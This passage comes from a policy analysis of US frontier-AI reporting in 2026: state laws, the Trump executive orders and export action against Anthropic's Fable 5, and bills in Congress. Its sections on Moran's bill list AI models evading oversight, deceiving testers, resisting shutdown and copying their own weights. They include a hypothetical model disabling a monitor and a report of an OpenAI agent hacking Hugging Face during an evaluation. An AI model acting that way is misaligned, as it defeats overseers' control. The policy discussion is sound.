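| Accidental release of model weights | Not listed | Always reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Also reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
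| Who reports incidents | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Harm to children from chatbots | Not covered separately | Plan and incident reports |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2028 | None |

HB 286 would have made every theft of model weights reportable, so it came closer than any of the three enacted laws to addressing the concern about theft in Biden's order. Its maximum fines were the same as those in the Illinois law.

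### The White House letter

The committee backed the bill 8 to 0 on January 27, with two members not voting, but it then stopped on the House floor. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) revealed the memo three days later and reported that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill.

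The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), whose body is a single sentence, declares categorical opposition to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda," without giving a legal argument or suggesting changes. KUER (2026) reported that Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Republican Senate sponsor, said the White House had expressed national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. That makes the objection hard to assess. The bill let companies redact anything that would endanger national security, and let the state consider those risks before passing reports to other agencies.

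The memo's role in killing the bill is less clear than many accounts suggest. Utah Public Radio reported in *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) that the memo came days before the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside without a vote. But the timeline in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows that the House circled the bill on February 5, a week before the date on the memo. The memo cannot have caused that step, although officials may have objected privately beforehand.

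The memo could well have kept the bill from coming back. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion and disagreement "to doom" the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the legislation. The House returned the bill to its Rules Committee on March 3 and shelved it for good on March 6.

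HB 286 never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that it died there. The error may come from confusion with a separate chatbot bill by Fiefia, which the Senate rejected by 15 votes to 12 on March 5 (PRIA, 2026).

### A second attempt in 2027

Despite the dispute, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the June Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he will enter the Senate in 2027. At the December panel, he said he would reintroduce the legislation in the coming session.

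Utah's new bill may require the audits that the first one lacked. According to Keith, Fiefia said lawmakers were considering whether to require audits by law and how to keep auditors independent of the companies that hire them. He thought the public strongly favored mandatory audits, but lawmakers wanted to introduce them without expanding government. Illinois offers one model, since private firms conduct the audits and the audited companies pay for them. California's independence rules could supply part of what the Illinois law left out.

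## What the federal executive did instead: voluntary model review and pressure on state laws

The White House memo opposing Fiefia's Utah bill offered no federal rule in its place because none existed. Since revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration has mostly relied on AI companies to volunteer their models for government testing. It departed from that approach in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, so far without the support of a new statute or court ruling.

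### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was preparing its draft rule on mandatory reporting, the AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the agreements, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

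Under the new agreements, developers may supply models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This lets testers examine what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. If the model refuses all their requests, they learn only how good the safeguards are.

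These agreements give officials more than Biden's order did in one respect, because CAISI can run tests itself, whereas Commerce would have received each company's account of its own tests. But signing is voluntary, and the agreements are for evaluations and research, so nothing suggests that a signatory must report its training runs or computing clusters. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements neither provided for public transparency about the tests nor included every frontier company. The May 2026 agreements brought in more companies, but some are still missing, including Meta, which is not among the five companies.

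### Executive Order 14409 and the 30-day look

The administration became more interested in unreleased models after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026. A preview version found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected partners so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

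An early draft of Executive Order 14409 would have made government review of frontier models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, would have given the government 90 days with each model. The version he signed on June 2 made the review voluntary and cut the period to at most 30 days.

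The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set a 60-day deadline and put three departments in charge: the Treasury; the Defense Department, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and codebreaking; and the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which was to receive all the reports under Biden's order, has only a consulting role in this one, through NIST.

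The departments first had to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials.

Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

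The order ties this review to a model's first release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release that press accounts often cite. The government might therefore see a model well before the public does. However, 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the NSA a model for two days would still comply.

The early access is meant largely to help defenders. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA was to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Biden's order had the broader aim of keeping officials informed about the most powerful models in general.

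Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without relying on a statute. The order cites no particular statute for its model review, whereas Biden had invoked the Defense Production Act.

### A framework the public cannot read

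The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed this but gave no details about its contents. The official also said there would be a meeting with industry partners that Tuesday. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and in mid-October.

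There is therefore no public list of participants. The five companies with CAISI agreements are obvious candidates, but those agreements are separate and with a different agency.

In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

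Some secrecy is reasonable. A published benchmark for hacking skills could help attackers choose a model, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the test itself classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. That seems workable, and the threshold of 10^26 operations could serve as the screen. It is much less clear why the procedures for lending a model to the government should be secret.

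### How this differs from the 2023 reports

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or a large computing cluster | A classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Timing | From the planning stage | While a model is under development, if the developer asks; access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
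| What the government gets | Written reports on plans, security, model weights and red-team results | Access to the model |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence through software tools, self-replication | Hacking |
| Who receives it | Commerce Department | The federal government, with the NSA deciding which models are covered |
| If a company declines | Fine or prison for willful refusal, under the Defense Production Act | No penalty in the order |

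Unlike a count of operations, a test of ability covers models that are dangerous despite modest training compute and excludes those that are large but harmless. But it can't give officials early notice of planned training, as the 2023 order did. It also depends on developers coming forward, because the NSA has no obvious way to find out that an unreleased model is above the threshold unless the company shows it the model.

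The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot judge the first two problems while the participants and criteria are secret, but the order itself limits the criteria to cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the review, though CAISI might still test it under one of its agreements.

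The analysts expected participating companies to collaborate more closely with the government but also to face more probing questions, possibly about a model's design, training data and red-team results. If so, the government could learn more about their models than it would have from the 2023 reports. The analysts also warned that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The same risk applied to the reports BIS had planned to collect.

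As far as outsiders can tell, neither the order nor the framework replaces the 2023 reports on computing clusters and the protection of model weights. The nearest substitute is a national security memorandum Trump signed on June 5. It directs defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI, which could include information sharing and joint testing.

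The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmark.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement on a single company. Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign person, even an employee working in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

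The government appeared to believe that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that this justified the letter. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, essentially asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it said it found that other public models could discover them too. Anthropic also said that before the launch, the company, the US and British governments, and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards.

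The letter gave no specific details of the danger, so outsiders had only the account of Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic's warning that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry is plausible if officials required that nobody ever find even a narrow way around a safeguard. But they may instead have been holding this model to a stricter standard because of its unusually strong hacking skills.

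*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was an export regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

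Mayer Brown found several problems with this use of the law. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. BIS had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. The firm accepted that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person.

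A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, and four days later BIS withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. According to DW, a letter from Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The withdrawal left little for a court to block, so the court may never decide whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

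In 2026 Commerce took Anthropic's model off the market within days of its launch, even though it had no standing right to the company's test results. Under Biden's 2023 order, Commerce could have demanded those results but could not have stopped the release.

### Is the voluntary system really voluntary?

OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 model on June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, and released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" on social media. OpenAI released the model more widely after the administration approved in July.

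The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, argues from these two cases that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had just seen what Commerce did to a competitor, so it had strong reason to agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, similarly describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggests that the "chaotic" action against Fable 5 may preview how the administration will regulate AI.

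Both cases predate the framework and show only how two companies responded in one month. Still, the critics' explanation of OpenAI's decision is convincing, because a company doesn't usually call its own voluntary choice bad news.

The threat probably makes the voluntary system more complete than its text suggests, since the largest developers will not want to refuse. It also makes the system easy to abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labeled it a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration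 might have done the same, but objected that no public rule or independent check governed the decision.

Anthropic and its critics nearly agree on this point. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that included such a power.

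### The accord of September 29

The administration then turned to commitments that companies would carry out themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) noted that Trump called it "self-policing."

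The companies agreed to set up controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Each company also promised an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review compliance.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or around early February 2027.

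Members of the task force met the companies on December 3 and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- by December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place;
- by January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aims to have held the first board committee review.

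The accord covers some subjects that Executive Order 14409 leaves out, including biological and chemical dangers and the behavior of models during training. Its auditors could start work a year before Illinois requires audits. But none of the steps agreed in December involves reporting to a federal agency, and the White House has not announced a penalty for missing a deadline. It is also unclear what the auditors will measure, because each company will write its own standards.

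### The campaign against state AI laws

The effort to block state laws began in Congress. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The administration then tried to get a similar result through executive action.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, used lawsuits and funding restrictions to put pressure on state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge these laws in court. States whose AI laws were considered "onerous" would lose access to a federal broadband program's funds for purposes other than building networks.

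The order did not seem to deter state politicians much. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported soon afterward that local lawmakers of both parties had no plans to stop passing AI laws, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. In Congress, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to deny federal funds for carrying out the order.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a set of legislative recommendations. A statute would be far more secure than an executive order but is difficult to draft. *Constitutional Collision*, from the law firm MBHB, argues that a successful statute would need a clear line between using AI and developing it. This distinction matters for frontier developer laws, which regulate development almost exclusively.

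The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, joined the campaign on July 1. It voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a state law gives way to a conflicting federal law even though Congress never expressly said it should.

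### The case for one national rule

The administration argues that the United States leads in AI because it has not burdened the industry with rules, and that a different law in every state would undo this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate, by the chief economist of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is not strong evidence.

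The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Those totals are reasonable evidence that a company selling AI products nationwide faces many different rules. They are weak evidence of the same problem for large frontier developers, which can largely satisfy the California, New York and Illinois laws by meeting the shortest deadline and paying for the one required audit.

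The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) described the June order on model review as building on the December order against state laws. If the administration removed the state laws before Congress passed a law of its own, frontier developers would have only voluntary arrangements and no general legal duty to report on their models to any American government.

### Can an order displace a state law?

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has repeatedly argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws and that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt them. He is plainly right about the president. The Constitution makes federal statutes superior to state law, but an executive order can displace a state law only where it rests on a power the president already has. Critics had cited the same limit when they objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production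 Act.

Executive Order 14365 partly avoids this objection, because judges decide the lawsuits it calls for, and its funding conditions leave state laws in force while making them more expensive to keep. But the task force still needs a legal argument that courts will accept, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models that the state laws could contradict.

The FTC's theory would base a conflict with state law on the existing federal ban on deceptive practices. That theory is hard to apply to SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because a company can easily obey both laws. A better argument might be based on secrecy. For example, the NSA could share its findings about a model with the developer under a nondisclosure agreement, and a state could then require the developer to publish its own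 assessment of the same danger. But California and Illinois let companies redact published documents to protect national security, which removes most of the conflict.

The courts have not settled these disputes. The Colorado case came closest to a decision, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. That law mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about people, such as hiring, not the training of frontier models. On May 14, 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements.

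In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC would get a ruling before Congress passed a law. So far, the more visible changes have been in state legislatures. Colorado weakened its law and Utah shelved its bill, though it is not certain that federal pressure caused either decision. SB 53 has stayed in force, and New York opened its register of frontier developers in November 2026, eleven months after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws.

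## Bills in Congress that would restore reports to the federal government

Only Congress can create a federal reporting duty that the next president cannot revoke alone. As of late November 2026, the federal proposals on frontier AI had not become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary from the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The bills differ most in who would receive the information. Representative Don Beyer's bill would have the FTC write disclosure rules that mainly serve the public. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department, as Biden's order did, but on dangerous events and capabilities instead of training plans.

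### Beyer's bill: disclosure rules from the FTC

Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the first AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023 with Anna Eshoo of California, and it expired with that Congress. He tried again on March 26, 2026, with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, gives the FTC a year to issue binding rules, which would apply 90 days later. Companies would have to disclose, among other things:

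- where a model's training data came from, how they collected it, and whether they keep data from users' conversations;
- the model's intended purposes, limitations and foreseen risks;
- its results on standard tests, including its precautions on twelve subjects that range from medical advice and elections to biological weapons;
- the computing power used to train and run it.

Most of this would appear on the company's website and on a central FTC site. The FTC would keep some of it private, such as details that would help someone attack the model.

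The sponsors were mainly concerned about consumers. In *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), an announcement from Jacobs' office, Beyer warned that a biased model could lead to rejected loan applications or faulty medical decisions. The announcement also mentions artists, who have little way of finding out what a model was trained on. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill.

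The bill would cover any company that offers a foundation model meeting any of four tests: more than 10^26 operations in training, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or high performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or similar interests. The tests for users and downloads would bring in popular models that fall well below the threshold in Biden's order. Because the bill covers only companies that provide a model to others, a developer that kept its most capable model for its own staff would not have to disclose anything about it. The bill also does not require notice of planned training runs.

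The bill exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the term. If it means a model whose developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, the exemption is narrow and makes sense, because the public can already inspect most of what the FTC would ask about. If publishing the weights is enough, the exemption would cover some very capable models whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

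The bill is stricter about redactions than California's SB 53. Companies could withhold information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, but the bill does not mention trade secrets. Developers would probably oppose that omission because they guard their training data closely, although the bill would require only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the data's sources.

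AI companies have asked for a federal transparency rule so that they can follow one set of requirements instead of several, as Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* reported. But Beyer's bill has no pre-emption clause, so companies would have to comply with the FTC's rules as well as the state laws. The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracking page *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*.

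### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

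Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a program that would examine a system's training data and weights, have red teams attack it, and arrange third-party evaluations. Biden's order had required developers to describe their own tests, but under this bill the government would test the models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does this under voluntary agreements, but developers could not decline the bill's tests. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

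Accounts of the bill disagree on whether a model would have to meet safety criteria before release. Nextgov reported that it would, which would amount to licensing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on a security regulation blog, found that the bill gave the Energy Department no regulatory oversight of developers and that the penalty enforced a duty to provide information. The second reading fits the rest of the bill better. The bill would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight that recommends "certification procedures" and "licensing requirements," according to the text on Congress.wiki. Senators would have little reason to ask for advice on licensing if the bill already required it. If the second reading is right, a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even after alarming test results.

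The department would have 360 days to submit the plan, which would have to cover findings on self-replication, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) and the automation of AI development. The department would also assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe unless governments intervene, welcomed this assessment in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI also approved of the bill leaving even nationalization open as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

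The blog mainly objected that compulsory disclosure backed by heavy fines is already "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into a real one. It may well be right, but the sponsors are fairly open about this. The bill's stated purpose, according to the copy in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is to give Congress the empirical data it needs for federal oversight. The blog also pointed out that the bill provides no new funding, which seems a more serious problem. Testing frontier models takes expensive computers and scarce specialists, and if the department held developers' model weights, it would also have to protect those weights from foreign spies.

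Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cosponsored the bill in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the committee to consider it, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. The bill was still in committee in June.

### Moran's bill: reports to Commerce within seven days

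Rep. Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, on June 25, 2026. He argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. That was true of the federal government, but California had required incident reports since January.

It helped his argument that Commerce had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline less than two weeks earlier. In a commentary on federal AI legislation, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, argued that even if that decision was justified, officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had improvised with powers designed for other purposes.

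The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers they cover. The bill itself sets no threshold for training compute or revenue. Commerce would have to give particular weight to whether a model has the dangerous capabilities the bill lists.

If Commerce set a capability threshold, it would need to know what a model can do before designating it, and the developer would not have to report until Commerce had designated the model. The NSA has the same problem under Trump's June 2026 order. Commerce could avoid this problem by using training compute as one of the "other" thresholds, or by sending developers a survey under the Defense Production Act. It would also have to decide whether to designate whole classes of models or name models individually.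 If it named individual models in a regulation, it would have to amend the regulation every time a developer built a new one.

A developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of the following had occurred:

- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive the people testing or operating it, resist being shut down, or gain access it is not supposed to have;
- someone steals model weights or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy its own weights out;
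- a model proves capable of materially helping with serious cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for national security or public safety;
- a model proves capable of giving people substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise obtain;
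- any of these dangers is narrowly avoided for reasons unrelated to the developer's own safeguards.

Commerce could add to this list by regulation. It could also shorten the seven-day deadline, and it would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

The bill's entry on near misses may exclude a case it appears meant to cover. Suppose a customer accidentally gets a model to produce a workable plan for an attack on a power grid, but has no wish to use it. The company's safeguards failed, and only the customer's lack of intent prevented harm. The bill gives "the absence of capability or intent" as an example of the kind of luck it means. But the developer would have to report the incident only if an attack had been reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, and an attack was never likely if the customer had no wish to carry one out.

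California, New York and Illinois require developers to report stolen weights only if someone is hurt. Moran's bill would require them to report a theft, or a serious attempt at one, within a week. It would also cover dangerous capabilities that a company discovers before release, when officials may still have time to prepare.

The entry on AI research covers only models that act "unprompted," so it excludes a model that researchers instruct to write code or design experiments. A laboratory could automate most of its research this way and have nothing to report under that entry.

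### What counts when it happens in a test

Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and Moran did not want a report every time they succeed. A company would not have to report an attempt to evade control if the behavior arose solely from a test designed to provoke it, customers are not using the model, and the behavior does not suggest that the model would act the same way in use. For example, a company probably would not have to report that an unreleased model hid its actions when a red team told it to, but it would have to report that the model switched off a monitoring program during an ordinary coding test.

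The exception applies only to attempts to evade control, not to the entries on dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to carry out advanced hacking. Under Moran's bill, the company would probably have had to report the hacking ability even though it appeared during a test, provided Commerce had already designated the model.

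Two days after the disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of dangerous systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore also not have covered the break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

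### Limits on using a report against the company

Reports would be confidential and exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and state disclosure laws. A company would not lose trade secret protection or legal privileges by filing one. The Commerce Department could share the reports with other agencies, including the intelligence services.

To encourage candor, the bill would limit how reports can be used, in addition to keeping them confidential. No one could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action.

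This protects the report but doesn't excuse the company's conduct. California's attorney general could still sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework after learning of the violation from an employee. But a state official who first read about the violation in a report shared by Commerce would have to show that the evidence came from somewhere else, and the developer's lawyers would dispute that. States might do better to rely on the incident reports they collect themselves, which Moran's bill leaves in place.

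The bill forbids regulating a developer on the basis of its own report, but a large exception for emergencies would let agencies use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Suppose a developer reported that its new model was unusually good at hacking, and Commerce responded with an export control order like the one it sent Anthropic. The developer would object that the order was based on its own report, and Commerce would answer that it was preventing a national security risk. The wording favors Commerce, because the exception overrides the other limits. A company with an alarming test result would therefore have reason to hesitate before calling it reportable.

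Commerce could fine a developer up to $2 million for a violation and count each day as a separate offense, so a report thirty days late could bring fines of up to $60 million. Commerce could also demand records, subpoena witnesses and open investigations. These powers would let it check a company's account against its internal records, whereas the 2024 draft rule left the problem of verifying reports largely unsolved.

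### How close this comes to the 2023 order

Moran's bill shares the central features of Biden's reporting requirement. The reports are compulsory, they go to Commerce in confidence, and they can concern models that the public has never seen. Neither measure gives Commerce a new power to stop a release. The capabilities on Moran's list also match much of what Biden wanted from red-team tests, particularly on biological weapons and hacking. The differences are in when a company has to report and how much:

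| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Moran's bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Large computing clusters | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Red-team results | Reportable whatever they show | Reportable if they reveal a listed danger |
| Security of model weights | Description of the precautions | Thefts, serious attempts and leaks |
| Near misses | Not listed | Reportable |
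| Notice to Congress | None required | Within 48 hours for urgent reports |
| Highest penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $2 million per day |

Because developers would report only after certain events, the reports would not tell Commerce who is training the next large model, or where. If a developer filed no report about biological weapons, Commerce could not tell from that alone whether the developer's tests had found nothing or it had not run any, since the bill does not require testing. Biden's order had a similar gap at first, but a developer that had run tests would have had to report reassuring results as well as worrying ones.

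On the other hand, Moran's design would give officials less to read, and they would be more likely to read it. Quarterly security descriptions from every developer could easily go unread, whereas a report of an attempt to steal a model's weights would get attention. The best system would probably include both kinds of report, because officials can respond to an incident faster if they already know which companies have comparable models.

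Moran's list may also produce too many reports. Phrases such as "could materially enable" and "important software" leave much to judgment, and a cautious company might report every new model that is better at finding bugs than the last. The bill directs Commerce to define the categories clearly and keep the burden down, so the extent of over-reporting would depend largely on how well it wrote the regulations.

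The requirement to notify Congress appears to contain a drafting error. Commerce must tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about urgent reports within 48 hours, and about "any report submitted under paragraph (2)" within 30 days, but paragraph (2) covers only follow-up reports. If the text is read literally, Commerce would not have to tell them about a non-urgent first report until the company filed a follow-up.

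Moran thought a reporting-only bill would have a better chance of bipartisan support than the broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released earlier in June, according to PYMNTS, which cited Reuters. In July his bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee with him as its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. His later bill with Lieu would require incident reports to Homeland Security within 15 days. If Congress passed both, a developer might have to report one event to two departments on two timetables.

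Moran now co-chairs the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI outline

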